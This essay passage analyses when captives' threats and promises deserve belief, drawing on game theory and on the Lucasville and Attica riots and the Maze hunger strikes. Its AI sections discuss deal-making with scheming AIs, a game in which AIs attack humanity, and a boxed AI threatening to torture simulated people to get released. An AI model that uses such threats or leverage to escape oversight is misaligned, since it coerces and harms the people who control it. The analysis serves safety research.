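When governments stopped cooperating, honour was often not enough to make prisoners keep their parole. The French general Charles Lefebvre-Desnouettes broke his parole in England during the Napoleonic Wars and escaped to France, where Napoleon gave him another command instead of sending him back. In 1862, the Union and the Confederacy agreed to release prisoners on parole within ten days of capture. The system broke down the following year, largely because the Confederacy refused to treat black Union soldiers as prisoners of war. The two sides also quarrelled over the nearly 30,000 Confederates whom General Grant had paroled at Vicksburg. Confederate officials declared many of these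 men exchanged without the Union's agreement, and the Union accused the men of returning to the fight.

The captor also risked fairly little by granting parole. Releasing a prisoner saved the money spent on guarding and feeding him, and if he broke his word, the enemy gained only one soldier. Parole's successes are therefore weak evidence for trusting a captive who could do enormous damage once free.

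The United States has since given up parole for its own captured soldiers. Its 1955 code of conduct for the armed forces tells them to accept neither parole nor special favours from the enemy. This makes a soldier harder to pressure into a deal, as the secret ballot does for a voter, but it also means he can't get out of a camp by giving his word.

### Agreements with AI systems

An AI system has no regiment that it would disgrace by breaking a promise, and under present law it cannot make a binding contract. Several recent proposals try to provide a substitute for these guarantees, so that people could bargain with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs.

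*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from a game between humanity and AIs about as capable as people. If each side leaves the other alone, both get a payoff of 3,000. A side that attacks while the other does nothing gets 5,000 and leaves the other with 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would be better off at peace.

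A treaty between people and AIs would not help, because a side that broke it successfully might leave no court to hear a case and nobody to bring one. A legal right not to be deleted would be a gift from people to AIs that burdens people, so AIs would expect people to withdraw it when it became inconvenient. People who expected AIs to become stronger would also have Fearon's reason to strike early.

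Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for time on someone's computers, a deal small enough for courts to enforce. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges both have earned more than the 5,000 each could have got by attacking. Property would also give AIs something to lose, as assets do for the contractor in Schelling's account. They argue that an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has no reason to fear a further penalty, whereas one with wealth and prospects does.

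Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. With their own numbers, this is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, short of the 5,000 needed. A 0.1 percent chance at each exchange that trade will end for good has the same effect. Larger gains from trade would fix this, and Salib and Goldstein call their figures schematic. They also acknowledge that the argument fails if people eventually have nothing that AIs want, and that even in their best case, a side that expects an attack should attack first.

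Other proposals involve promises that people make to an AI under their control, so the captor is the one who needs to be believed. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden, who studies how people might cooperate with AIs that have other goals, points out that an AI is badly placed to judge such promises because people control so much of what it remembers and perceives. A human prisoner can be fairly sure that his imprisonment is real, but developers routinely test AIs on invented situations, so an AI that receives an offer has good reason to think it is another test.

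Finnveden's answer is a policy that states when people will be honest with AIs. Under one rule in *Being honest with AIs*, developers would decide in advance which situations might require a genuine deal, and would then neither lie to an AI in such a situation nor trick it into thinking it was in one. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* offers wording for such a policy that companies could adopt. It concedes that the policy works only if the AI believes the company has really adopted it. The AI learns of the policy from the people who control what it sees, so part of the original difficulty remains. A long public record of kept promises might help if it reached the AI by routes that would be hard to fake.

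People can also compensate an AI for its doubts by offering more generous terms, as Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* recommends. If an AI would help in return for a certain payment but sees only a one in four chance of receiving it, people would have to offer about four times as much. The proposal concerns AIs that have their own goals but are too weak to have a good chance of seizing power, and that could help people stop more dangerous AIs built later. Such an AI could do its part while people still control it, so they wouldn't have to release it before it kept its promise, and only the human promise would be in doubt. These deals don't depend on whether the AI has any inner experience. In the news site Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says that AIs need only act as if they were able to make deals.

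A deal that requires people to let an AI grow beyond their control is much harder to defend. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), considers an AI that people can still shut down. They agree to let it become far more intelligent than they are, and in return it promises to use a large share of the universe's resources for a future they would find wonderful. The page advises against such a deal, partly because the AI probably wouldn't value keeping promises for its own sake. Once it no longer had anything to fear from people, it would have no other obvious reason to keep its promise.

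*Honorable AI* explores a plan that instead depends on an AI keeping its promises even in extreme situations. It suggests that such an AI might be easier to make or identify than an equally honourable human, but it assumes that people could detect whether the AI was lying about the deal. They could watch whether it kept small promises while confined, but an AI that planned to break the deal would have good reason to keep those promises until then.

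## How captivity weakens a threat, and when it strengthens one

A guard will usually take a threat less seriously from a prisoner in a locked cell than from someone at large. The **discount principle** is the rule that a threat deserves less belief because a captive makes it. Five separate reasons support it. The captive may lack the means to do the harm, and may expect punishment for doing it. The captive also can't easily prove anything, has to speak through a channel that the captor controls, and would make the threat whether or not it was true.

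A captive who lacks the means to carry out a threat, or who fears punishment for doing so, is less likely to cause the harm. The other reasons for doubting a captive's threats only stop the captive from convincing anyone of the danger without reducing it, so a captor can't conclude from them that he is safe.

### Means and punishment

The credibility of a threat, p, is the chance that the threatener is able to do the harm multiplied by the chance that an able threatener would go through with it. Suppose a free person threatens a harm of 100, and the target puts these chances at 0.8 and 0.5, so it expects to lose 40 by refusing. Locking the same person up might cut the chances to 0.1 and 0.2, which reduces the expected loss to 2. If complying means a loss of 10 and the target trusts that it will prevent the harm, the target should comply with the free person and refuse the prisoner. But the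 estimate of 0.1 is too low if the captor's searches missed a knife in the mattress or a friend outside.

Punishment makes a prisoner less willing to carry out a threat. In the game where a threatener demanded 40, the threatener would lose 10 by carrying out the harm, so a penalty of 15 for backing down made the threat believable. A captor who can add a punishment equivalent to losing 50, such as a year in solitary confinement, raises the loss from acting to 60. The prisoner would then need a penalty of more than 60 for backing down, and few prisoners have that much to stake.

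A captor can also punish a captive for making a threat. Prison Legal News reported in *Don't Want Out of Prison?* that two prisoners in the South Dakota Penitentiary faced federal charges over threatening letters to a judge in Oregon. Neither man could have reached Oregon without help, and the authorities knew where to find them.

### Proof and the channel

Schelling observed that it is easier to prove something true than something false. A man can ask a reputable doctor to confirm the state of his health, or show his audited accounts to prove his income. But a captive can call on doctors and auditors only if the captor lets them in.

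A captive who proves he can carry out a threat often loses the ability to do so. A free man can show his gun and keep it, but a guard who sees a prisoner's knife will take it away. Some threats can still be carried out after a demonstration. If a prisoner's friend outside holds ten embarrassing letters, the friend can publish one and still have nine.

Economists distinguish claims a speaker can prove from claims he can only assert. In models of provable claims, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to two papers of 1981, people can withhold information but can't lie. Silence then counts against the speaker, because someone with good evidence would have produced it. A captor should be careful about reasoning this way if guards would confiscate the evidence or forbid the demonstration, because even captives who could prove their claims would then keep quiet, and the lack of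 proof would mean very little.

A captor who controls the captive's communications can read a threat before anyone else does and keep it from the public, so the captive can't publicly stake a reputation on carrying it out. The captor may also refuse to listen. Schelling pointed out that a racketeer can't sell protection if he never finds the customer at home, and that a kidnapper can't collect a ransom if he can't reach the relatives. He even suggested a law, which he admitted was perhaps impractical, that would lock up all the interested friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred.

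Refusing to listen works only before the sender is bound to the threat. Schelling added that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good after that. If a prisoner planted a bomb before his arrest, a warden who refuses to hear him only keeps himself from learning about it.

Isolation can even help the captive. Schelling noticed that someone known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because the other side's announcements can't deter him. For example, if rioting prisoners have barricaded themselves in a workshop with no telephone or radio, they won't hear the warden declare that he will never bargain.

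### A threat that anyone would make

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 captives, or 1 percent, are able to do some particular harm. 60 percent of them threaten to do it, and so do 60 percent of the other captives, since a threat might get them out and they lose nothing by making it. The captor hears 6,000 threats, 60 of them from captives who could carry them out. The chance that a captive who makes the threat can carry it out is therefore 1 percent, the same as before he spoke.

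A demonstration can be better evidence if captives who can't carry out the threat find it hard to fake. Suppose 90 percent of the captives who can carry it out would pass the demonstration, but only 1 percent of those who can't.

| What the captor observes | Able captives | Unable captives | Chance that the captive is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat | 60 | 5,940 | 1% |
| A failed demonstration | 10 | 9,801 | 0.1% |
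| A passed demonstration | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Two passed demonstrations | 81 | 1 | 99% |

Under Bayes' rule, the effect of evidence depends on how much more often able captives produce it than unable ones do. Both groups are equally likely to make the threat, so the threat doesn't change the probability that a captive is able. Able captives are 90 times as likely to pass the demonstration, but if half of the unable captives could also pass it, a pass would raise that probability only to about 1.8 percent. The last row also assumes that the two demonstrations are independent, but a prisoner who passed the first by bribing a guard can probably pass the second with the same guard's help. And p depends on whether the captive is willing as well as able, and a pass may not change the probability that he is willing.

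The bare threat is **cheap talk**, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and that binds nobody. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a firm that has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and an applicant called Sally who alone knows how able she is. If Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and miserable in one above it, the firm can ask her, because she has no reason to lie. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the firm will learn nothing from her claim.

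A captive who demands release is like Sally when she wants the better-paid job. Wolitzky (2024) states the general result in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT: if the speaker always wants the listener to choose "yes", cheap talk is uninformative in every equilibrium, so the listener does best to act on what he already believed.

Between these extremes, talk can carry rough information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that a speaker whose interests partly overlap with the listener's in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Take a sick prisoner whose illness is equally likely to lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. The doctor wants to match the dose to the illness. The prisoner wants 10 more than that, and dislikes missing his preferred dose in either direction. He can't credibly report an exact number, because he would exaggerate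 if the doctor believed him. He can credibly say "mild" below 30 and "serious" above it. The doctor then gives 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A prisoner at exactly 30 would most like 40, which is 25 away from both doses, so he gains nothing by lying. A prisoner at any other level strictly prefers the dose for his true range. If the prisoner wanted 25 more instead of 10, he couldn't credibly report even the range.

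A captor can sensibly believe what a prisoner says about his fever but doubt his claim to have a bomb. The prisoner may want a larger dose of medicine than he should have, but he doesn't want an unlimited one, so what he asks for still depends on how ill he is. He wants to be freed whether or not he has a bomb, so he has reason to claim he has one either way.

Farrell and Rabin remark that people don't seem to lie as much as game theory suggests they should, and that listeners usually start from the plain meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Some captives who can't carry out a threat may therefore be too scrupulous to make one. This doesn't help the captor much. If captives who can carry out a threat make one twice as often as those who can't, a threat raises the chance that the captive can carry it out only from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

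Attaching a cost to threats might help more. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves that free messages can't inform when every kind of sender wants the listener to cooperate, and shows that even a very small cost can make them partly informative if it weighs more heavily on some senders than on others. A captor could create such a cost by punishing threats that prove empty. If this left only a tenth of the captives who couldn't carry out a threat willing to make one, while every captive who could still did, a threat would raise the chance that the captive was able to act from 1 percent to about 9 percent. Punishment for all threats alike, which the South Dakota prisoners faced, may also frighten able captives into silence.

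People who protect American judges have found that even free people's threats are a poor guide to danger. *Judging Threats* describes how researchers at the US Marshals Service examined more than 3,000 threats received since 1980 and what came of them. Their work and that of other researchers showed that the person who threatens is not always the one who poses the greatest danger, contrary to the accepted wisdom that a direct threat is the clearest sign of danger. If threats don't show whether a captive is able to do harm, silence doesn't either. A captor who worries about a 1 percent risk after a threat had the same reason to worry before it, so it makes sense to also search the cells of captives who have made no threats.

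### Nothing left to lose

Having nothing to lose removes a reason for a prisoner to hold back, but he still needs a reason to act. This qualifies the claim, often made, that such a prisoner is especially dangerous, and also Schelling's remark that an enemy must be left some tolerable recourse if he is not to react "like a trapped lion".

Suppose again that the prisoner loses 10 by carrying out the threat, and that a captor who still has punishments available can add 50 to that loss. Some prisoners would also lose standing worth 15 with their fellow prisoners if they backed down.

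| Can the captor still punish him? | Would he lose standing by backing down? | Loss from acting | Loss from backing down | Does he act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 60 | 0 | no |
| yes | yes | 60 | 15 | no |
| no | no | 10 | 0 | no |
| no | yes | 10 | 15 | yes |

A prisoner serving life without privileges, with nobody watching him, has no more reason than a free man to carry out a threat that would also hurt him. He needs a motive as well, such as pride, anger or an audience. Once he has one, his captor can't deter him, because there are no punishments left to use.

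A prisoner who expects his captors to kill him, by contrast, loses 100 if he stays quiet. If an attack gives him an even chance of escape, he loses only 50 on average by attacking. He would attack without making any demand, so announcing the attack is a warning rather than a threat. The captors can change this by making it safe for him to back down and stay quiet.

### Threats that survive confinement

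Some threats require almost no means to carry out. The man on the porch who says he will stab himself unless he gets $10 threatens only his own body, so he could make much the same threat from a cell. Schelling had heard secondhand that patients in mental hospitals sometimes cultivate a disregard for injury that gives them power over the staff. One might threaten to cut a vein in his arm unless the staff let him do something.

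Confinement may even make this threat stronger. The householder can shut the door and tell himself that the stranger is none of his business, but hospital staff have taken charge of their patient and will be held responsible if he bleeds to death. In the compliance rule, H is the harm as the target values it, so a captor who is responsible for a captive's life has more to lose from this threat than a passer-by does.

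Armies use the same weakness on purpose. Schelling wrote that a small force of troops that can't escape is more firmly committed to full resistance than one that can. The American troops stationed in Europe during the Cold War could not have defeated the Soviet army, but Slantchev argues that their deaths would have obliged the United States to fight. Schelling cited a comparison of such troops to the plate glass window of a jewellery shop, which anyone can break but not without causing an uproar. A captive can rely on such a reaction only if somebody powerful would care about his death. Soldiers who can't retreat fight to the end only if surrender looks worse, so they still have a way out if their enemy is known to treat prisoners well.

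Locking up a captive can also leave the captor with the "last clear chance" to prevent harm. A saboteur might set a timer before his arrest and hide the device where only he can find it. If the device exists, he can't be bluffing about what he will do next, because he can't stop it from his cell. Schelling mentions a related tactic that the economist Arthur Smithies called "coercive deficiency", in which a government department spends its annual budget so early in the year that nobody can refuse it more. Anyone who holds a prisoner similarly has to supply the prisoner's food and medicine.

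The captor may be able to use this last chance to prevent the harm without releasing the captive. If evacuating the building would be less damaging to the police than freeing the saboteur, they should evacuate it. The tactic gets a captive released only when release is the least damaging way left to prevent the harm.

### Constraints that a captor imposes

Captivity usually weakens a captive's threats because the captor chooses the constraints and takes the captive's weapons first. A general who burns the bridge behind his army, by contrast, leaves it able to fight but unable to retreat. When captivity does strengthen a threat, it is often because the captor has by mistake put the captive in a similar position, taking away his alternatives but leaving him the means to do harm.

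A captive also doesn't have to prove a constraint that the captor imposed, such as a locked door, but he does have to prove one that he claims to have imposed on himself. But Slantchev requires a constraint to be irreversible as well as observable before it adds credibility, and the captor can reverse his own constraints by restoring privileges, promising a safe surrender or opening a second exit. He can't so easily undo a barricade that the prisoners have welded shut from inside.

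People who choose a constraint also show how far they will go, as when prisoners weld themselves into a workshop. Being locked in by guards gives no such evidence about a prisoner.

Captors can bind themselves too. Schelling's examples include the time lock on a bank vault and the numbered traffic ticket that an officer can't erase. Once the officer has written down the licence number, the driver gains nothing by threatening him. Similarly, a prison can make sure that no guard who talks to prisoners carries a key to the outer gate. The prisoners have to know this beforehand, or one of them may seize a guard who can't open the gate.

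### Which harms to discount

These cases suggest that confinement is a reason to doubt a captive's threat only if it blocks the threatened harm. A prisoner who threatens to burn down the warden's house needs an accomplice or an escape, so the warden can discount the threat heavily and look into the prisoner's visitors. But the same prisoner can stop eating or set fire to his mattress without leaving his cell, and confinement does not prevent him from naming his accomplices in court. The captives whom Schelling imagined facing one gunman could not safely plan together, but only fear prevented any of them from rushing him.

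The narrower principle covers only whether a captive has the means to carry out a threat. A prisoner who sees the same guard every morning can hit him, but his threat to do so may still be empty because he would be punished for it. The guard has reason to consider the prisoner's motives because the attack is possible, but that alone is no reason to believe the threat.

To discount a threat because the captive is confined, a captor also has to know what the confinement blocks, and may be badly mistaken about this. A boxed AI that threatens torture is a hard case because the torture would take place inside the computer that confines it. The gatekeeper can prevent the AI from sending anything but messages, but this does not obviously prevent the torture.

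When confinement keeps a prisoner from doing harm, releasing him may enable him to do it. Suppose the warden estimates the chance of an attack on his house at 0.02 while the prisoner is confined and 0.1 once the prisoner is free and resentful. If the harm is 100, then (p − q)H = (0.02 − 0.1) × 100 = −8. The warden would then do better to refuse, even if releasing the prisoner had no other downside.

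## What prisoners have done when their threats were doubted

On 14 April 1993, a spokeswoman for Ohio's prison system told reporters that rioting prisoners had made "a standard threat" when they said they would kill a hostage. The next morning, prisoners strangled a guard. People often retell the case as a warning against calling a captive's bluff, and the later trials produced enough testimony to check how well it supports that warning.

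### The siege at Lucasville

The riot began on Easter Sunday, 11 April, at the Southern Ohio Correctional Facility in Lucasville. The warden had ordered tuberculosis tests by injection, which Muslim prisoners believed their religion forbade. According to the Supreme Court of Ohio's *State v. Robb* (2000), prisoners seized a wing called L block and took twelve guards hostage. They released four badly injured guards the same day and kept eight. More than 400 prisoners stayed inside, led by the heads of three gangs: a group of Muslims, the white-supremacist Aryan Brotherhood and the Black Gangster Disciples.

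The authorities held the ground outside and the utility tunnels underneath, and on Monday morning they cut off water and electricity. They also controlled most of what the prisoners could say to the public. *Layers of Injustice* (2013), which Staughton Lynd wrote for the American Civil Liberties Union of Ohio as an advocate for the convicted prisoners, describes how prisoners built a loudspeaker to broadcast their demands to reporters. A state helicopter drowned it out, and it stopped working when the authorities cut the power. The prisoners then wrote messages on bedsheets and hung them from the windows.

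The hostages were locked in with the prisoners, so officials could doubt the prisoners' willingness to kill a guard but not their ability to do it. By Tuesday searchers had found the bodies of seven prisoners, so some of the rioters were plainly willing to kill. But a living hostage was useful to them. When prisoners caught a guard named Robert Vallandingham, Jason Robb of the Aryan Brotherhood told them not to hurt him because "we need him". This reason to spare a hostage is weaker when there are eight, since prisoners who kill one still have seven to bargain with.

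The prisoners had also been making threats since Monday without acting on them. According to *State v. Skatzes* (2004), their negotiator, George Skatzes, told officials in one telephone call that they had "just cost an officer's life", but no guard died then.

On Wednesday morning the prisoners used a new bedsheet to threaten that a hostage would die if the authorities didn't meet their demands within three and a half hours. When reporters asked about the threat, the spokeswoman, Tessa Unwin, said prisoners had threatened such things from the beginning. She also called their demands "self-serving and petty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mutinous Prisoners Given Food, Water*. The deadline seems to have passed without a killing, since officials said later that day that they were fairly certain all the hostages were alive. That afternoon they sent in the first food since Sunday, and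 after a long telephone conversation with the prisoners they were "very pleased with the progress".

At about nine on Thursday morning, Skatzes telephoned again. He said that unless water and electricity were back by 10:30, "it's a guaranteed murder". The state did not restore them. At about 11:10, officials saw four hooded prisoners carry Vallandingham's body into the exercise yard. The Los Angeles Times' *Prison Guard Held Hostage Found Dead*, published the next day, says the body was found at 12:20 on Thursday afternoon.

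### Whether the remark caused the killing

In WYSU's *It's been 30 years since the Lucasville prison riot* (2023), a reporter who covered the siege gave the popular version, that a spokeswoman dismissed the threat and the enraged prisoners strangled a guard. The guards' union took much the same view in August 1993. Its report, which Lynd quotes at length, argued that publicly discounting the threat left the prisoners "almost forced to kill or maim a hostage" to keep their bargaining strength. The union thought Unwin, the spokeswoman, should have given the usual "no comment". It conceded that nobody could establish the precise reason for the murder, but found credible the former hostages' belief that her blunder was the direct cause.

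The prisoners had battery-powered radios, and some of those hostages heard them react to the broadcast. Larry Dotson, a guard who was blindfolded, recalled prisoners shouting that the authorities didn't think they were serious. Another guard, Anthony Demons, was in a cell with Vallandingham when the broadcast came on. He recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Inmates Say They’re Willing to End Siege, Call for Attorney* that neither of them could believe what she had said.

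Moyer (2001), in *State v. Sanders*, the appeal of the Muslim leader Siddique Abdullah Hasan, also found that the remark "infuriated the inmates" and that the gang leaders then met and decided to issue an ultimatum to prove they were serious. But Moyer wrote that the leaders had met earlier the same Wednesday, before they heard the remark, and agreed without dissent to kill a guard. They held off only because Anthony Lavelle, who led the Black Gangster Disciples, told Hasan afterwards that killing a guard wouldn't accomplish anything. Wolff (2003), in *State v. Skatzes*, an earlier appeal in Skatzes's case, wrote that the broadcast "exacerbated" unhappiness that slow negotiations had already caused. The final ultimatum demanded water and electricity, and Dotson reported that Demons, on the day of his release, blamed the death on the decision to cut them off.

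The remark may have been decisive and still have been a fairly small part of the pressure on the prisoners. Suppose that killing a hostage would do them 60 units of harm, mostly through later punishment, and that backing down again would do them 50, through lost bargaining strength. They then hold off, as they did on Wednesday. If public dismissal raises the harm from backing down by 15, to 65, they kill one. In this example the guard would have lived without the remark, although it accounted for less than a quarter of the 65.

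These numbers rest on the assumption that the prisoners acted as one person with one plan. Staughton Lynd and Alice Lynd, writing on behalf of the convicted men, dispute that. They say that a secret recording of Thursday's meeting contains no decision to kill anyone. In their account, the leaders agreed to ask once more for water and electricity and to meet again in the afternoon if the state refused, and Lavelle, disgusted by what he took for cowardice, then walked out and organised the killing himself. The courts relied heavily on prisoners who had turned state's evidence, including Lavelle, who had good reason to spread the blame. But the Lynds are advocates, and much of their case also rests on what prisoners said.

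If they are right, Skatzes was threatening something that most of the leaders hadn't yet decided to do and couldn't prevent. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" works in a similar way, except that the leaders wouldn't have known they were making one. Officials could then have judged the leaders' intentions correctly and still underestimated the danger to the hostages.

Vallandingham's widow and several former hostages later sued the prison department, partly over the release of "false public information", which Lynd takes to mean Unwin's remark. The department settled before trial and paid the widow $850,000. A settlement isn't an admission of fault, and the suit made several other complaints, including that the steel-barred refuges where guards had been trained to hide were not secure.

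Unwin's description was accurate when she gave it, as Lynd accepts, because none of the earlier threats had been carried out. But a captor's estimate of whether prisoners will act can become wrong once the prisoners hear it. This is a reason for captors to keep their doubts private, which they can do while still refusing the demand.

### What the prisoners got

Robb had told the other leaders that only a killing would make the authorities take them seriously, and that his threat on Tuesday had started things moving. Before the murder, the authorities had refused to let the prisoners speak to the media unless they first released a hostage. After it, on Thursday evening, they let Skatzes make a live radio broadcast, and the prisoners released a guard in return. The prisoners released Demons after a television broadcast on Friday, which left five hostages. So the killing may have reversed the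 order of the exchange, though it didn't get the water and electricity back by the deadline. Two years earlier, New York had made a similar concession without a death, when prisoners holding three guards at Southport asked for a television interview, received it and surrendered.

The Lucasville siege ended on 21 April, when 407 prisoners surrendered. By then, prisoners had killed Vallandingham and nine other prisoners. The warden had signed a list of 21 undertakings, but the prisoners needed a reason to believe them, because they would have no hostages once they came out. Niki Schwartz, a Cleveland lawyer, helped provide one. He later testified that the authorities weren't legally bound by an agreement made under duress, so he refused to go on unless they meant to honour it. The authorities gave him their word, said they should have been doing many of the things on the list anyway, and asked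 him to vouch for them to the prisoners. Schwartz had taken part in a major lawsuit over conditions in another Ohio prison, which presumably made him easier to trust than the warden.

Lynd thinks the state betrayed the prisoners on the points that mattered most, but accepts that it kept its word on many of the 21 points. In most of them the state promised little. Prisoners had been allowed one five-minute call a year to their families and friends, and the state agreed to try to speed up its plans for a new phone system. It promised a "complete review" of the rules on mail and visits. It also transferred more than a hundred gang members to other prisons straight after the surrender, as agreed.

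The dispute is about two points, which promised fair and impartial criminal proceedings and no retaliation against any prisoner or group. Neither promised an amnesty, so prosecuting prisoners did not in itself break them. The authorities counted fifty trials, forty-seven of them ending in guilty findings or pleas, and five men received death sentences. Lynd complains that investigators chose the leaders first and looked for evidence afterwards. Two prisoners who had nearly died at the rioters' hands swore that, before the investigation started, officers had named the leaders they wanted to convict. A prosecutor later told a filmmaker that he didn't think Robb and Skatzes had really been in charge. Schwartz called the state's handling of the promise of fair prosecutions "an absolute disaster". Appeal courts nevertheless upheld the convictions of Hasan and Robb. In Hasan's case, Moyer added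 that prison authorities have no duty to negotiate in good faith with prisoners who hold hostages.

The state mostly kept the promises that it had little reason to break. It had strong reasons to break the two in dispute, because about 26,000 people in southern Ohio signed petitions and form letters demanding that the state use its death penalty. The prisoners had hung a bedsheet demanding protection for their leaders, but after the surrender they had no way to enforce it.

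### Eight other riots

Useem, Camp and colleagues (1995), in *Resolution of Prison Riots*, studied eight American riots from 1986 to 1991 for the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department. Prisoners took hostages in most of the riots and often threatened to kill them. The study reports no hostage killings.

Useem and colleagues support part of the union's reasoning. They argue that prisoners who have publicly promised to harm hostages may find it psychologically hard to back down, and they count this as a disadvantage of negotiating, because talks give prisoners time to make such promises. They also repeat the police rule that a negotiator should never dismiss a hostage-taker's demands as trivial, however odd they seem. At Coxsackie in New York, the leader of a riot that had wrecked a high-security unit chiefly wanted to telephone his stepfather, and officials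 arranged the call. The prisoners had beaten their hostages and feared that guards would take revenge, so officials also set up a video camera to record the surrender. This made the state's promise not to retaliate easier to believe, because guards who broke it would have been filmed.

At the federal penitentiary in Atlanta in 1987, refusing a demand outright did less harm than the police rule might suggest. Cuban detainees held more than a hundred hostages and insisted for six days on a guarantee that they could stay in the United States. Officials avoided a direct refusal because they feared for the hostages. When a negotiator finally told the detainees that they would not get the guarantee under any conditions, they didn't retaliate, and the talks moved on to things the government could grant. The negotiator had rejected their demand without suggesting that they were bluffing, whereas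 at Lucasville Unwin publicly belittled both the demands and the threat.

Cutting off supplies is also a poor explanation of the Lucasville killing on its own. Officials cut the water and heat at Atlanta, turned off the electricity at Coxsackie and at Mack Alford in Oklahoma, and withheld food at Talladega in Alabama. Prisoners in all four places responded by bargaining or by holding out. The pressure did become dangerous at Talladega, where the detainees grew more hostile towards the hostages after days with very little food. Officials sent food in, partly to calm the detainees and partly to make them less watchful. A rescue team then attacked before dawn and freed the hostages without serious injuries.

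Two other riots ended soon after officials threatened force. At Kirkland in South Carolina and Camp Hill in Pennsylvania, officials ordered prisoners over loudspeakers to lie face down while riot squads deployed in plain view. The prisoners gave up without harming their hostages. Useem and colleagues advise officials to give such an ultimatum only if they fully intend to act on it, since they will be less credible next time if they don't. The prisoners at Lucasville had the same problem after three days of making threats they didn't carry out.

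Useem and colleagues say that their eight riots don't represent all prison riots, and Lucasville is famous largely because a hostage died. Cases chosen this way can't give the probability that a captive will act on a threat. They can also make dismissing threats look more dangerous than it is. Suppose officials publicly dismiss a threat in 300 of 400 sieges, and prisoners kill a hostage in 1 percent of sieges whether or not officials dismiss the threat. Three of the four killings will follow a dismissal, although dismissing the threat made no difference. Few people write books about the other 297 sieges in which officials dismissed a threat, but a researcher would need those cases to find out whether dismissal makes killings more likely.

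A single well-documented case can still refute a general claim, such as that captives never carry out threats that will bring them terrible punishment. Several witnesses also testified that the leaders at Lucasville talked about killing a guard so that their threats would be believed. This direct evidence of motive fits the reputation motive, but it doesn't show how often prisoners reason this way.

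### Attica

In September 1971, prisoners at Attica prison in New York took 40 guards and civilian employees hostage. Talks collapsed after a guard died of injuries from the takeover and Governor Nelson Rockefeller refused the prisoners' main demand, an amnesty. On the last morning, prisoners held knives to hostages' throats in view of the police, as a threat to kill them if there was an assault. The authorities then attacked.

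Ten hostages died in the assault. Officials at first blamed the prisoners, but autopsies showed that the hostages had died of gunshot wounds, and only the state's forces had guns. The Los Angeles Times' *Legacy of Deadly Attica Riot Is Nonviolence* (1991) reports that police gunfire killed ten hostages and 29 prisoners. The official inquiry, the McKay Commission, reported the same total of 39 in 1972. Prisoners had killed three other prisoners during the uprising.

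At Attica, a prediction that the prisoners would not cut the hostages' throats would have been largely right, but this did not make the hostages safer, because the authorities opened fire on a yard where hostages and prisoners were mixed together. The prisoners' knives may have made the shooting worse, since a policeman who believes that a prisoner is about to kill a hostage has a reason to shoot at once. A captor deciding whether to refuse a demand therefore has to consider the harm his own next step may do as well as the chance that the captive will carry out the threat.

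The episode doesn't show that the threat was empty either. The shooting gave prisoners very little time to act, and some may have been unwilling to kill while others never had the chance. Prison officials mainly concluded that they should wait. Twenty years later, officials in New York and Maryland still cited Attica as their reason for talking to hostage-takers instead of storming the building.

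### Hunger strikes

A prisoner on hunger strike threatens to let himself die unless the authorities meet his demands. Starvation takes weeks, so the authorities can see the threat becoming more serious, and either side can end the strike until quite late.

In October 1980, seven Irish republican prisoners in the Maze, a prison outside Belfast, stopped eating. They wanted the British government to treat them as political prisoners, which included letting them wear their own clothes and excusing them from prison work. They gave up after 53 days, with one of them close to death, believing that the government was about to offer a compromise. When the offer failed to satisfy them, Bobby Sands began a second strike on 1 March 1981. The end of the first strike gave some reason to expect that this one would collapse too. Sands died on 5 May after 66 days, and nine more men had died by the end of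 August.

The 1981 hunger strike was better designed than the one in 1980. The seven men in the 1980 strike started together, so whoever weakened fastest put pressure on the other six to settle. In 1981 the men started at intervals, and others replaced those who died. Each death made the next man's threat easier to believe, much as a donor's first small cuts in aid make the threat of later cuts believable.

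The government still refused. After the first few deaths it could hardly have thought the rest were bluffing, so disbelief doesn't explain the refusal. In the compliance rule, p was high, but the government judged that D, its loss from conceding political status, was greater than the harm the deaths would do. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, regarded the strikers as convicted criminals who had chosen to die.

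The strike ended because the prisoners' families could undo their commitment. A man near death from starvation loses consciousness, and his family then decides whether he is treated. From the end of July, some families asked doctors to save their sons, and once it was clear that more would do so, the threat lost its force, however determined the men were. The families were like Schelling's third party who holds a bet and can release the person who made it. Of the 23 men who took part in 1981, ten died, but that fraction depended as much on relatives and doctors as on how many of the men were willing to die.

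The prisoners called off the strike on 3 October. Three days later the government announced that prisoners could wear their own clothes, one of their central demands. It still refused political status. Conceding after the strike ended presumably looked less like giving in.

Captors can also take this threat away by force-feeding, as Britain did with imprisoned suffragettes. The practice was brutal and caused a public outcry, and in 1913 Parliament passed a law that became known as the Cat and Mouse Act. Prisons now released a hunger striker when she became dangerously ill and took her back to finish her sentence when she had recovered. This let the government avoid a death in custody and still make her serve her sentence, provided the police could find her again. Some suffragettes went into hiding.

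## A boxed AI that threatens simulated people: what the gatekeeper can check

The gatekeeper of a boxed AI can't watch a threat being carried out, as prison doctors can when a hunger striker weakens. He sees only text, and the people the AI threatens, if they exist, are programs inside the computer. But he may know a good deal about the computer, the data the AI has received and what the AI would gain by torturing anyone.

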